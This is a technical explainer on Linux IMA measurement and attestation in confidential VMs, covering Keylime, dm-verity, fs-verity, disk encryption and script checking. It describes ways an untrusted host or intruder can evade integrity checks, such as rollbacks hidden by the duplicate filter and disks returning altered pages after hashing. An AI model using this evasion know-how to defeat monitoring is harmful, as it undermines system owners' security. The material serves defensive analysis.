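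`boot_aggregate = H(PCR_0 || PCR_1 || ... || PCR_9)`

IMA's boot aggregate originally covered only PCRs 0 to 7, which left out the kernel and its command line. Drocco (2020) added PCRs 8 and 9, where a boot loader such as GRUB can record them. The SHA-1 version still covers only PCRs 0 to 7, to avoid ambiguity.

To check this entry, a verifier replays the boot log to compute the ten register values, hashes them together and compares the result with `boot_aggregate`. A match indicates that the runtime list follows that boot but does not prove it, because the kernel computes the value itself and a compromised kernel could insert the aggregate from a good boot. A careful verifier therefore also requests a quote that covers PCRs 0 to 9.

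The TPM's driver has to be ready before IMA creates its first entry. On some machines, including some Arm systems, the driver starts too late, and IMA reports that it found no TPM. In August 2026, the Linux kernel (2026) gained an option to start IMA slightly later. This option gives the first entry a different name, so a verifier can tell that IMA started late and might have missed files read before then.

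### Choosing what to measure

Each policy rule has an action and conditions for applying it. These rules are typical:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `measure func=BPRM_CHECK` | Measure every program that anyone executes |
| `measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ uid=0` | Measure every file that the administrator account, root, opens for reading |
| `dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994` | Skip files on tmpfs, a file system that Linux keeps in memory |

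IMA applies the first rule that matches, so policies usually list exclusions at the top. Rules can also match a file's owner or security label. For example, an administrator can exclude log files by label, because root reads many of them and their contents change constantly.

Linux includes a policy called `tcb` (trusted computing base), which an administrator can select on the kernel command line. Under this policy, IMA measures executed programs, files mapped into memory as code, and files that root opens for reading. It skips file systems such as proc, sysfs, debugfs and securityfs, whose files are mostly views of the kernel's current state.

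Excluding tmpfs is riskier, because tmpfs can hold ordinary programs. Developers changed this exclusion in the built-in policy in January 2025, and according to the Linux kernel's change log, measurement lists may now include files that earlier versions left out. Unlike `tcb`, Keylime's example policy also skips overlayfs, the file system through which containers commonly access their files.

IMA measures very little if it is enabled without choosing a policy. *Securing Confidential VMs in Public Clouds*, by Asadujjaman, Pontes and colleagues, reports tests on a TDX virtual machine in which the measurement list had one entry under the default setting and 1,978 under the `tcb` policy. The one entry was presumably `boot_aggregate`, and a verifier that checked only whether the list replayed correctly would have accepted the one-entry list.

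A verifier therefore needs evidence of the policy as well as the list. If the policy is built in, the measured command line can provide that evidence. An administrator can also replace the built-in rules with a custom file, which systemd loads early in boot. On systems that accept unsigned policies, new rules could be written directly to the kernel without IMA measuring them. Two changes from August 2026 close this gap for policies that use the new records. IMA can now measure the text an administrator writes, before interpreting it, and the complete policy when it takes effect.

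### Refusing a file

IMA can also enforce file integrity through a feature called appraisal, which compares a file with an approved value stored in its `security.ima` attribute. If they don't match and IMA is in enforcing mode, the kernel refuses access. Sailer and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2004, loading the kernel's cache with the hashes of trusted programs and stopping any program whose hash wasn't there. Linux has included appraisal since version 3.7, released in 2012.

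The approved value can be a plain hash or a digital signature. If the host of a confidential VM alters a program on an unencrypted disk while the VM is off, it can also replace a plain hash so that the altered program passes, but it cannot produce a new signature without the private key. A companion feature, the Extended Verification Module, can protect plain hashes from this kind of change by adding a keyed hash over the file's security attributes.

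Signatures also save the verifier from listing every digest, but a signature identifies a file less precisely than a digest does. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* warns that signatures don't prevent someone from renaming a signed file or replacing it with an older signed version.

A measurement list lets a remote verifier apply its own standards, even if they change after the program has run. Appraisal instead decides inside the guest whether to allow a file, so a verifier that relies on it must confirm that the right kernel booted with appraisal in enforcing mode and with the right keys. IMA can measure the keys that the guest loads, which lets the verifier check them in the measurement list. In `fix` mode, IMA writes new hashes to the files instead of refusing them, which is useful for preparing a disk but offers no protection.

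### IMA on TDX without a TPM

On SEV-SNP, IMA can use PCR 10 of a vTPM. TDX guests already have registers that appear in the hardware report, so extending one of those would be simpler, but *IMA and EVM Concepts*, in the IMA documentation, lists a TPM as a requirement for measurement. Without a TPM, IMA still builds its list, but it fills the boot aggregate with zeroes and no register protects the entries. The list would look much the same as one backed by a TPM, but an intruder who took over the guest could rewrite it.

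Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a modified kernel in which a new function extends an RTMR instead of PCR 10 when IMA adds an entry. Intel also changed the template hash from SHA-1 to SHA-384, because RTMRs accept only 48-byte digests. IMA's hooks and policies work as before. Intel published this as reference code and warned that the official Linux kernel might never include it.

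That warning has proved correct so far. Bao, a Google engineer, wrote in spring 2024 that the kernel hadn't merged the feature and that no such patch had appeared on its main mailing list. In 2025, Gong's *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* proposed separating IMA from the TPM and letting it use interchangeable drivers for a TPM, TDX or Huawei's VirtCCA.

Bottomley (2025) objected that the proposal duplicated TSM, Linux's existing layer for confidential-computing hardware, and said IMA should use TSM instead. Zohar (2025), who maintains IMA, wanted to keep existing security guarantees, with the TPM as the default, and asked whether IMA would have to support several kinds of register at once. Gong posted another version, *IMA RoT*, for the 6.6 kernel of openEuler, a Linux distribution.

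The changes to IMA between late April and early August 2026 do not add RTMR support, and one of them still describes IMA as tightly integrated with the TPM. On a standard kernel, a TDX guest therefore needs a vTPM for IMA, and the verifier must trust the environment that runs the vTPM. From Linux 6.16 onward, a program could instead copy IMA's entries into RTMR[3] through the sysfs interface. This would be weaker than Intel's method because the program would record each file only after the guest had started using it, so an intruder who gained control quickly enough could stop the program before it recorded the file.

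### A modified kernel in the public cloud

Asadujjaman and colleagues found that the TDX images offered by major clouds did not measure applications into any register, so an unwanted program added to an image could pass attestation. In 2024, they built and tested their own modified kernel, which extended RTMR[2] with a SHA-384 hash for each IMA entry. The kernel worked on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, but Azure did not let guests use the processor instruction it needed.

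Checking RTMR[2] against a single expected value would fail whenever an application created an extra temporary file that IMA measured. The researchers' verifier therefore replays the list one entry at a time and accepts it if the result at any point equals a value calculated in advance. This took 0.022 seconds for a list of 1,978 entries.

This method ignores everything after the match, so it accepts new files at the end of the list. It would also accept a malicious program that started later, unless the verifier also checked the remaining entries. The expected value also depends on the order of the earlier entries, which can vary between boots. Using RTMR[3] instead of RTMR[2] would at least keep the kernel's register stable on Google's machines.

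### How Keylime judges the list

Keylime's verifier checks each entry in the IMA list separately. It repeatedly requests the list from the agent on each machine, along with a quote covering PCR 10. After replaying the list, it compares the entries with a runtime policy, a file the customer writes to specify which entries to accept. This policy is separate from the IMA policy inside the guest, which specifies which files to record.

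A Keylime runtime policy maps each path to one or more acceptable digests. It can also exclude paths by pattern and list the public keys that may sign files. If an IMA log entry has an unknown path, a wrong digest or an invalid signature, Keylime marks the machine as failed and stops polling it. Its documentation suggests testing this by creating a script that isn't in the policy and executing it as root. In the example output, the verifier reports one file missing from the policy and 781 good entries.

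Keylime has tools that build a first policy from a running system's files or from its IMA list. The documentation calls these policies a starting point and recommends creating the real policy on an isolated computer. If a software publisher signs its files, the customer can approve the signing key instead. Keylime can get the key from IMA's record of loaded keys, after checking the key against the runtime policy.

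Keylime can respond only after a program has started. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Keylime on rented physical servers, in which an unapproved script was run on one server. Keylime could detect a violation in under one second. It then signaled the other servers to stop accepting the affected server's network key. The whole process took about three seconds, during which a program could still send data out.

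Keylime also doesn't check by itself that a machine is a confidential VM. Intel says this check requires another service. The SVSM prototype used a modified version of Keylime that includes it.

### What measurement costs

Researchers have measured IMA's overhead on very different machines:

| Test | Machine | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Map a file that IMA has already measured (2004) | Desktop PC with a TPM chip | 0.08 microseconds |
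| Map a new 2-byte file, including the TPM extend (2004) | Same PC | 5,430 microseconds |
| Compile the Linux kernel as root (2019) | Physical server with a simulated TPM delay | Not noticeable |
| Start IMA with RTMR extension, compared with unmodified IMA (2024) | TDX VM on Google Cloud | Not significant |

Sailer and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of measurement requests were for files the kernel had already measured and that hadn't changed since. Most of the delay therefore comes at startup and after updates, when many files are new. At the 2004 speed, the 1,978 entries from the later TDX test would take nearly 11 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the TPM chip. A confidential VM doesn't send its measurements to a physical chip, and Narayanan and colleagues found that extend operations on a vTPM are much faster.

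Large files take longer to hash. The 2004 PC hashed about 80 megabytes per second, so a 1-megabyte file added about 13 milliseconds. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues chose kernel compilation as a test because it reads many files and executes many programs, and they ran it as root so that IMA would measure all of them. They called the test unrealistically demanding but found no noticeable slowdown.

Asadujjaman and colleagues repeated each configuration in the TDX test 30 times, but their result is narrower because they timed startup by the last message that IMA wrote to the kernel's log. IMA may write that message before the guest has loaded most of its files, so the comparison may miss most of the RTMR extensions. None of these tests timed a confidential VM under its normal workload.

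IMA's list also takes up kernel memory, and until recently the only way to shorten it was to reboot. Zohar (2026) submitted changes for Linux 7.2 that let an administrator export entries and then delete them from the kernel. A monitoring agent can delete exactly the number of entries that the verifier has already checked, while IMA continues to add new ones. Deleting entries doesn't change PCR 10, so a verifier that joins later needs either the exported entries or a PCR 10 value, saved at the time of deletion, that it has reason to trust.

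## When does an IMA log differ from what actually ran?

An IMA list can match PCR 10 when replayed and still misrepresent what ran in the VM. It may lack an entry for a program that ran, or it may hold the digest of content that the program never used. A verifier can also reject a healthy VM whose list is accurate because a routine update added unfamiliar digests to the list.

### One entry per file

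Wang (2025) wrote to the kernel's integrity mailing list about problems that came up while testing Keylime with IMA. The IMA documentation says that a verifier doesn't need to recheck measurements it has already verified. Wang doubted this advice because IMA normally records a file only once per boot.

Suppose the document-summarising VM has a text converter with a security flaw, and an update fixes it:

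| Event | New entry in the IMA list? |
|---|---|
| The VM runs version 1 from `/usr/bin/convert` | Yes |
| An update installs version 2 at the same path, and the VM runs it | Yes |
| Someone puts version 1 back at that path, and the VM runs it | No |

Wang's team got the last result whether or not the restored file had a new inode (the file system's internal record of a file). The likely cause is IMA's duplicate filter. The kernel keeps a table of the template hashes already in the list, and a template hash depends only on the file's contents and path. Version 1 at its old path has the same template hash as before, so IMA adds no entry and doesn't extend PCR 10.

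IMA can also fail to log a program that runs from a new location. It records on a file's inode that the file has been measured, and moving the file within one file system doesn't change the inode. This matters if the verifier ignores certain directories, as Keylime's policies allow. If a program first runs in an ignored directory and is then moved to an ordinary one, its only entry is under the ignored path, and running it again gives the verifier no new entry to check.

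One of IMA's developers said of the moved file that IMA does not guarantee anything about paths. It records the content that a process reads, because malicious content can corrupt the process wherever it was stored. Patches to protect directories were written years earlier, but the work stalled. The developer agreed that IMA still needed a good way to detect a rollback to an old version, and suggested measuring which programs are out of date.

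In a reply that Wang quotes, Zohar, IMA's maintainer, said that an updated package normally creates a new inode, which IMA measures at first access. That explains the second row of the table but not the third. Zohar added that developers had discussed making IMA discard its "measured" notes after a configurable time. Nobody had submitted a patch, and Zohar said one would be welcome.

With such an expiry, IMA would log the moved file, since the new path gives a new template hash. It would not log the restored version unless it also accepted duplicate entries. Linux has a build option that allows duplicates, `IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, but it is off by default.

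An IMA list therefore shows which contents the VM has loaded at least once since it booted, but not how often a program ran, when it last ran, or whether it is still running. If the publisher withdraws version 1 of the converter, the verifier should search the whole list for that version's digest, including entries it approved months ago. If it finds the digest, it should assume that version 1 may still be in use until the VM reboots. A verifier that saves only the last register value and reads only new entries can't search the earlier ones, so it should also keep the old digests.

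### Measuring a file and then using it

IMA has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A digest describes a file at the moment IMA reads it, and the content may change before the program uses it.

IMA can detect one form of the gap, in which a program inside the guest writes to a file while another program is reading it. It then adds an integrity violation record to the list. This happens in two situations:

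- A program opens a file for writing while another program still has it open for reading, after IMA has measured it.
- A program opens a file for reading while another program already has it open for writing.

The record has zeroes in place of the template hash, and IMA extends PCR 10 with a value of all one bits. A verifier has to make the same substitution when it replays the list. The record identifies the file but not the contents the reader received.

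Administrators must choose which IMA violations to tolerate. Services constantly write to log files that root may be reading, so a verifier that rejected every violation would reject many healthy machines. A violation involving a program or shared library is more serious, because the VM may have executed content that nobody can identify.

Appraisal has a similar limit if it uses plain hashes. According to *IMA concepts* in the IMA documentation, the kernel in enforcing mode checks a file against its stored hash when the file is read, and updates the hash after a write, when the last writer closes the file. If a program inside the guest has permission to change a file, appraisal will accept the altered file because the stored hash matches the new contents. The altered file still gets a new entry in the measurement list if the policy covers it. Signed files don't have this weakness, because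 the kernel can't sign the new contents.

IMA can record a violation or update a hash only if the guest's kernel handles the write. If the content changes directly on the disk, bypassing the kernel, IMA can do neither.

### When the disk returns different content

*Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller et al., 2020) tested IMA with a disk that sometimes returned different content for the same file.

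Linux keeps recently read file content in spare memory, called the page cache. When a small program starts, IMA reads the whole file to hash it, and the kernel then runs the cached copy, so the content is read from disk only once. But if the file is too large for the cache, or the kernel has dropped parts of it to free memory, the kernel reads the missing parts from disk again. IMA doesn't hash them a second time because the kernel has no record of a write to the file.

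In one experiment, a virtual disk returned the original content at first and altered content on later reads. The guest ran Linux 5.4, with IMA appraisal set to refuse files whose hashes didn't match. A 1 MiB program that started and finished immediately ran unaltered. With a 768 MiB program, which was larger than the guest's 512 MiB of memory, the disk replaced all but 14 of the 201,216 memory pages under test, and IMA did not detect the changes.

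Programs that exceed a machine's memory are rare, so the researchers also tried smaller ones that paused for two minutes while another process used up memory. The table gives the average share of the tested program code that the disk replaced:

| Program size | Other process uses 1 MiB | 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 1% | 64% | 100% |
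| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |

In the final test, the 1 MiB program was run twice, with the page cache emptied in between. The second run used the altered content throughout. In all of these tests, IMA had hashed the original file, so a remote verifier would have received an approved digest that no longer matched the running code.

Bohling and colleagues acknowledge that malicious disks are outside the scope of IMA's original design and that the conditions for the attack don't exist on every system. They think small industrial controllers with little memory are the most likely targets, and they cite known cases of tampering with hardware in transit to argue that the threat is real.

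A malicious disk is already part of the threat model for a confidential VM, because the untrusted host supplies the disk. The test disk used in the research was a modified part of QEMU, the program that provides virtual disks on many hosts. The host can see which blocks the guest requests and when it requests them again. A cloud VM usually has far more than 512 MiB of memory, which makes rereading less frequent, but a VM that runs for months will drop and reload many file pages. The guest's owner and the verifier can't tell from the IMA list which pages were reloaded.

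Later kernels haven't closed this gap in IMA's ordinary mode. Zohar's reply shows that in February 2025 a "measured" note still did not expire. Expiry might not protect a running program anyway, because the kernel can reload its pages without the file being reopened. Bohling and colleagues suggested that the kernel could store hashes of randomly chosen blocks and reread those blocks later. That would catch a malicious disk only some of the time, perhaps after the altered code had run. They also recommended investigating dm-verity and fs-verity, which check content each time it is read from disk.

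### How dm-verity checks a whole volume

dm-verity protects a read-only volume with a tree of hashes. The builder of the VM image splits the volume into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit into one hash block of the same size. The builder then hashes those hash blocks, packs the new digests into further blocks, and repeats this until only one block is left. The hash of that block is the root hash.

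An 8 GiB volume has 2,097,152 data blocks, and its tree has three levels:

| Level | Number of blocks | What each block contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,097,152 | Part of the file system |
| 1 | 16,384 | Digests of 128 data blocks |
| 2 | 128 | Digests of 128 blocks from level 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Digests of the 128 blocks from level 2 |

The tree takes up about 65 MiB, or 0.8% of the volume. When the guest reads a data block `B0`, the kernel needs one block from each level, `B1`, `B2` and `B3`, and checks that

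`H(B0)` is in `B1`, `H(B1)` is in `B2`, `H(B2)` is in `B3`, and `H(B3) = root`

with each digest in the position that belongs to that block. (In practice, the hash also includes a fixed value called a salt.) The kernel keeps hash blocks that it has already verified in memory, so most reads need fewer steps. If a comparison fails, the read returns an error by default, and the program never receives the content.

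If the host alters one data block, it would also have to alter the digest in `B1` to hide the change, which changes the hash of `B1`, and so on up to the root. The host can't alter the root hash because it is in the guest's protected memory. The host can still make reads fail, but it can't return an older version of a block, because only one version of each block matches the root hash.

Bohling and colleagues identify this checking on every access as the main difference from IMA. However, dm-verity has an option for slow machines, `check_at_most_once`, that makes the kernel verify each data block only on the first read. Turning this option on in a confidential VM would restore the gap that the 2020 experiments exploited.

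### How the root hash gets into the evidence

dm-verity enforces the root hash it receives, whatever that hash is. If the host could choose both the disk and the root hash, it could supply a matching pair of its own. The root hash therefore has to reach the guest by a route that the hardware report covers. With measured direct boot, it can work like this:

1. The builder creates the volume and its hash tree, and writes down the root hash.
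2. The builder adds the root hash to the kernel command line. systemd, for example, accepts it as `roothash=` followed by the hexadecimal value.
3. The VM starts, and the launch digest covers the command line through the table of hashes.
4. A program in the initial RAM disk reads the root hash, sets up dm-verity with it and mounts the volume.
5. The verifier compares the launch digest with a reference value computed for that exact command line.

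If the host changes the root hash before launch, the launch digest changes. If it keeps the root hash but attaches a different disk, reads fail after step 4. On Google's TDX machines, the same command line goes into RTMR[2], so the verifier would check that register instead. Meta's image for WhatsApp stores the root hash in the initial RAM disk, which the launch digest also covers.

The verifier needs evidence of the program in step 4 as well as the root hash, because a different initial RAM disk could ignore `roothash=` and mount something else. Measured direct boot provides that evidence. The volume's owner also has to stop the guest from loading software from elsewhere, because verifying the system volume does not protect a program that an administrator downloads to a second, writable disk.

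IMA remains useful alongside dm-verity because it can record which files on the volume the VM loaded. If dm-verity checks every read, any later reread of those files must match the same root hash. Files that arrive after boot can still change between measurement and use unless something else protects them.

### Checking one file with fs-verity

fs-verity builds the same kind of tree for a single file. Once a program has finished writing the file and turns fs-verity on, the file system stores the tree as additional data for the file and makes the contents read-only. From then on the kernel verifies each page of the file as it comes in from the disk, including pages it had dropped from memory. The rest of the file system remains writable, which suits a VM that downloads large files after it boots.

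The file's fs-verity digest is a hash of a short description that includes the tree's root hash and the file's size. It differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so a verifier needs a separate reference value for it, but the kernel can report the digest without reading the whole file again.

On its own, fs-verity doesn't establish that a file is the right one. The host could replace an unprotected file and its hash tree, and the new file would pass fs-verity's checks. A trusted part of the guest has to compare the digest with an approved value or record it. Kernel developers were already discussing a link between IMA and fs-verity when Bohling and colleagues published their work, and Linux 5.19 added one in 2022. An IMA rule can request the fs-verity digest, which IMA then records in its list instead of the ordinary file hash. That entry applies to every later read of the file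 as well as the first. Administrators have to enable fs-verity on the files and write the rule themselves, so a standard IMA policy doesn't provide this benefit.

fs-verity also leaves out file names, permissions and directories. A host that alters the file system's own records could make a path lead to a different file. The verifier would still see the digest of any file that IMA measured, but it couldn't rely on the path, much as IMA's developers warned about moved files.

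### Why encrypting the disk is not enough

A confidential VM that stores private data usually encrypts its disk so that the host can't read it, but the guest normally can't detect whether the host has changed the encrypted data. LUKS2, the standard format for encrypted disks on Linux, usually uses XTS mode, which encrypts each sector into one of the same length and so leaves no room for a check value. The guest therefore decrypts whatever bytes the host returns and passes the result on.

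If the host changes an encrypted 16-byte block, the guest decrypts it to nonsense that the host can't choose, but damage in a well-chosen place might still disable a check. The host can also keep a copy of an encrypted sector and return it later. If the company tightens the summarising service's configuration on day 30, the host can return the sector from day 29. That sector still decrypts correctly because its position and key are the same, so the guest would go back to the looser settings without any error.

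Authenticated encryption adds a check value to each sector, computed with a secret key. Bohling and colleagues call it an efficient countermeasure because a disk without the key can't produce valid altered data. The check catches newly forged data, but an old sector returned with its old check value still passes. Detecting an old sector requires a record of the current state in a place the host can't reset, as it does for the saved state of a persistent vTPM. Encrypting temporary storage with a fresh key at each boot makes copies from earlier boots useless, though the host could still return an older sector from the same session.

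| Protection | When the guest checks content | If the host alters a block | If the host returns an older copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMA alone | When IMA hashes the file | Undetected if the reread comes after hashing | Undetected if the reread comes after hashing |
| dm-verity | On each read from the disk | The read fails | The read fails |
| fs-verity, with the digest in IMA's list | On each read from the disk | The read fails | The read fails |
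| LUKS2 in its usual mode | Never | The guest receives garbled data | The guest accepts it |
| Authenticated encryption | On each read from the disk | The read fails | The guest accepts it |

Encrypted disks have another weak point in the settings that tell the guest how to decrypt them. Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, which let someone with access to the storage extract confidential data and modify the disk's contents. The problem was the LUKS2 header, a block of settings at the start of the disk that names the cipher. The host supplied the header, no measurement covered it, and the guest could accept one that specified a cipher providing no encryption.

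Trail of Bits concluded from the WhatsApp audit that a guest must treat unmeasured data as hostile. Following that rule, measured code in the guest can fix the problem by copying the disk header into protected memory, comparing the cipher and other settings with fixed expected values, and opening the disk using that same copy.

### When an update looks like tampering

Ordinary updates also produce digests that a verifier doesn't recognise. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) gives three reasons why it is difficult to list the acceptable digests before each update: packages have complicated dependencies, the resulting configuration can depend on the order of installation, and security updates arrive on no fixed schedule.

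Margie Ruffin, Chenkai Wang and colleagues studied the problem in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a case study of Keylime. The Discovery Accelerator Institute at the University of Illinois lists it among the papers at a June 2025 conference in Naples. *PRA-TLS* reports that unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail in the study's experiments, producing false alarms. The study also identified five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade detection through IMA. Wang's messages to the kernel developers, sent four months before the conference, probably describe some of them: the moved file, the restored old version, and scripts that an interpreter reads.

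A false alarm can disrupt a server that has only installed an update missing from its policy. The server would lose its network connections as quickly as the one in the test by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, and Keylime could also revoke the keys for its encrypted disk. Administrators who deal with false alarms every week may be tempted to exclude more directories from the policy, which makes real changes easier to miss.

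Kernel bugs can add to the alarms. One such bug, fixed in a copy of the kernel source hosted by Radix Linux, affected IMA rules that select files by security label. After an administrator removed a security policy module, IMA could treat a rule as matching when it no longer applied, and so measure extra files. The extra entries would be accurate, but a verifier might have no reference values for them.

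### Generated policies and signed files

Ruffin and colleagues responded to the problems by generating policies dynamically. In general, a service outside the VM can download new packages before the VM installs them, hash their files, and add the digests to the verifier's policy. The VM then has to install exactly those packages, because if it updated directly from a public repository, it could receive a newer version than the one the service hashed.

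*PRA-TLS* says the generated policies mitigate the problems in the study, though the verifier still has to monitor machines continuously. The policies help more with false alarms than with missed changes, because they are used to judge the entries in a list and can't supply one that the kernel never wrote. Wang told the developers that some of the issues might not be solvable entirely outside the kernel.

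A verifier can approve a publisher's signing key instead of every digest only if each file has its own signature. Linux package signatures typically cover the whole package, so a verifier can't use them to check a single installed file. *File Signatures Needed!* (Berger, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2016) presented a way to add a signature for each file to the RPM and Ubuntu package formats. When the VM installs such a package, each file's signature goes into its `security.ima` attribute, and IMA can include the signature in its measurement list for the verifier to check.

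In 2021, Ozga and colleagues wrote that proposals of this kind hadn't won enough support from Linux distributions. Fedora has since added file signatures to its packages, but signatures don't cover everything an update changes. Packages can contain scripts that edit configuration files during installation, and the edited files have no publisher's signature. Neither does `/etc/ld.so.cache`, an index of shared libraries that each machine builds for itself, which appears in the sample IMA list that Bohling and colleagues printed. Signatures also wouldn't expose version 1 of the text converter, even if it did leave a new entry, because its signature is still valid.

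Ozga and colleagues addressed the scripts and the old versions with a trusted software repository, which sits between the VM and the public repositories. It works in three steps:

1. It compares several mirrors, which are public copies of the repository, to determine the latest version of each package. With 2f + 1 mirrors, it can tolerate f that are under an attacker's control.
2. It rewrites installation scripts so that their effect on the configuration is predictable.
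3. It signs the resulting files with a key held in an Intel SGX enclave, where the administrator of the machine can't read it.

The system could process 99.76% of the packages in the main and community repositories of Alpine Linux, and it made the repositories 3.6% larger. Comparing official mirrors on three continents took up to 2.2 seconds. Processing packages took 1.18 times as long on average inside SGX as outside. The verifier no longer needs a digest for each update, but it has to trust the new repository's code and signing key.

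In their June 2025 talk *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, Sturmann and Peters listed accessible policy generation and methods for handling system updates among the things still needed to make remote attestation feasible.

A confidential VM with a dm-verity system volume avoids many of these alarms, because nobody can install packages on the running volume. The company applies updates while building a new image, calculates the new root hash and launch digest, and gives the verifier one new reference value for the whole system. Every update requires a restart, which begins a new IMA list without the old converter's entry. If someone managed to run version 1 again, IMA would therefore record it.

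## Can scripts, interpreters and JIT-compiled code be measured?

A dm-verity volume stops the host from changing the scripts stored on it, but it doesn't record which of them the VM ran, and a script can also reach the VM by another route. IMA has trouble recording scripts because the kernel executes only machine code. An interpreter, such as Python or Bash, reads the script's text and carries it out, so the kernel handles the script like any other data file a program opens.

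### One Python program, started five ways

Suppose the document-summarising service has a program called `convert.py`, whose first line names Python as its interpreter. The table shows which files appear in the IMA list when root starts it in different ways:

| How Python gets the program | Policy that measures only executed programs | Policy that also measures files root reads |
|---|---|---|
| Run directly, as `./convert.py` | Script and Python | Script and Python |
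| As an argument, `python3 convert.py` | Python | Script and Python |
| From the file on standard input, `python3 < convert.py` | Python | Script and Python |
| Downloaded and piped straight to Python's standard input | Python and the download program | Python and the download program |
| As text in the command itself, after `-c` | Python | Python |

In the first row, the kernel reads the script's opening line and starts Python. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'*, IMA measures both files because the kernel calls it once for each. In the second row, the kernel executes only Python, which then opens the script as ordinary data. The piped program has no file, and the code in IMA's main source file, *ima_main.c* (Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues), skips anything that isn't a regular file.

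Even a direct run is only partly recorded under the first policy. If `convert.py` imports other Python modules, Python opens them for reading, so the policy does not record them. A module compiled to machine code is recorded if the policy covers files that programs map as code.

All five rows include the same entry for Python. A verifier that recognises this digest can confirm that the VM ran the Python interpreter. Because the interpreter can execute almost any instructions, the verifier needs other evidence to identify the ones it executed.

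### Why measuring every read doesn't solve it

An administrator could have IMA hash every file that any program reads. IMA's measurement list would then include most scripts, along with clients' documents, the service's configuration and its temporary files. According to openEuler's *Protection for Interpreted Applications*, nobody can prepare reference values for such files in advance, which makes a policy based on reads unusable in practice.

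A service that summarises 10,000 different documents a day could add 10,000 entries that the verifier can't judge. The entries could also leak information, since anyone with a copy of a document could recognise its digest. And an entry wouldn't show whether Python ran the file or only read it.

The `tcb` policy limits the problem by measuring only files that root reads. But administrators often run services under ordinary accounts for safety, so the policy doesn't measure the scripts those services pass to an interpreter.

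### How an interpreter can ask the kernel

Only the interpreter can distinguish the programs it runs from the other files it opens. Linux 6.14, released in 2025, gave interpreters a way to pass this information to the kernel. Salaün (2024), in *Script execution control*, traces the idea to CLIP OS, a hardened system that had used an earlier form of it for more than a decade. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list four previous designs, each with a different kernel interface.

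The accepted design adds a flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, to `execveat`, a system call that normally starts a program. With a modified Python, it would work like this:

1. Python opens `convert.py`.
2. Python calls `execveat` with the open file and the new flag.
3. The kernel makes the checks it would make before executing the file. These include the file's permissions, whether its volume allows execution, and the rules of any security modules.
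4. If the IMA policy covers executed programs, IMA hashes the script, adds an entry to its list and extends the register.
5. The kernel returns zero if it would allow the execution and an error if it wouldn't. It doesn't run the script.
6. Python decides whether to continue.

In step 2, Python passes the open file rather than a path because another program could replace the file at that path between the check and the read. Step 4 comes from *ima: instantiate the bprm_creds_for_exec() hook* (Zohar, 2024), a change that measures and appraises scripts when an interpreter asks the kernel to check them. The kernel can normally refuse a file that fails appraisal, but here the interpreter enforces the result.

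The new entry looks the same as one for a program that the kernel executed. Any program can make this call on a file it can access, so the entry shows that a program made the call on the script, but not that an interpreter then ran it.

### What the two securebits do

Many existing scripts would fail the check. Berger (2024), replying to Zohar's patch, pointed out that `sh foo.sh` and `python foo.py` work today even if the script lacks execute permission, which the new check requires. An interpreter that always enforced the kernel's result would break those scripts.

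Linux therefore lets administrators choose how interpreters apply the check, using process flags called securebits, which are inherited by the programs a process starts. When `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` is set, an interpreter should run a script file only if the check succeeds. When `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is set, it should refuse typed commands and text that doesn't come from an approved file. Each flag has a lock that prevents a process from clearing it later.

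The kernel's source includes a toy interpreter with 28 tests of this behaviour. It responds as follows:

| Input | Neither bit | Restrict file | Deny interactive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script with execute permission | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Script without it, as an argument | Runs | Refused | Runs | Refused |
| Script without it, on standard input | Runs | Runs | Refused | Refused |
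| Text from a pipe or after `-c` | Runs | Runs | Refused | Refused |

According to Salaün (2024), in *samples/check-exec*, an interpreter should always make the check and use the securebits only to decide whether to enforce the result. IMA can then record scripts even on systems that don't yet restrict them. But the kernel tests execute permission before it calls IMA, so if neither securebit is set, a script without execute permission can fail the check and still run without IMA recording it.

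For a verifier to get a complete list of scripts, both bits must therefore be set and locked for every process that might start an interpreter. IMA's list doesn't contain the securebits, so the evidence for them has to come from the measured system configuration, such as a dm-verity volume holding the settings for each service.

The bits also allow `eval`, a function in many languages that runs text as code. An approved script could download a string and pass it to `eval` without opening another file. The verifier has to look for this in the script's source.

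### A script can change after the check

When the kernel executes a file, it normally prevents other programs from opening that file for writing. It doesn't do this for a script when an interpreter only checks whether the script may be executed. *Add O_DENY_WRITE* (Salaün, 2025) proposed a flag that would let interpreters block writes to a script while reading it. Brauner, a maintainer of the kernel's file-system code, rejected the flag because it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable, and Salaün agreed that it wasn't a good approach.

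In the same discussion, the IMA developer Roberto Sassu explained that IMA's test for integrity violations skips executed files because it relies on the kernel to block writes to them. The new check uses the same path as execution, so it skips the test too. If another program already had the script open for writing, the text could change after IMA hashed it, and the measurement list would contain no violation record. Sassu proposed adding the test to that path, but the version of *ima_main.c* that includes the new check still doesn't run the test there.

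Copying the script into memory doesn't remove the problem, since the file could change between the check and the copy. Scripts on a dm-verity volume don't have this problem because nobody can write to them. If the administrator also forbids execution on every other volume and sets both securebits, a cooperating interpreter will run script files only from the protected volume. The verifier could then rely on the volume's root hash instead of a reference value for each script.

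### Which interpreters make the check

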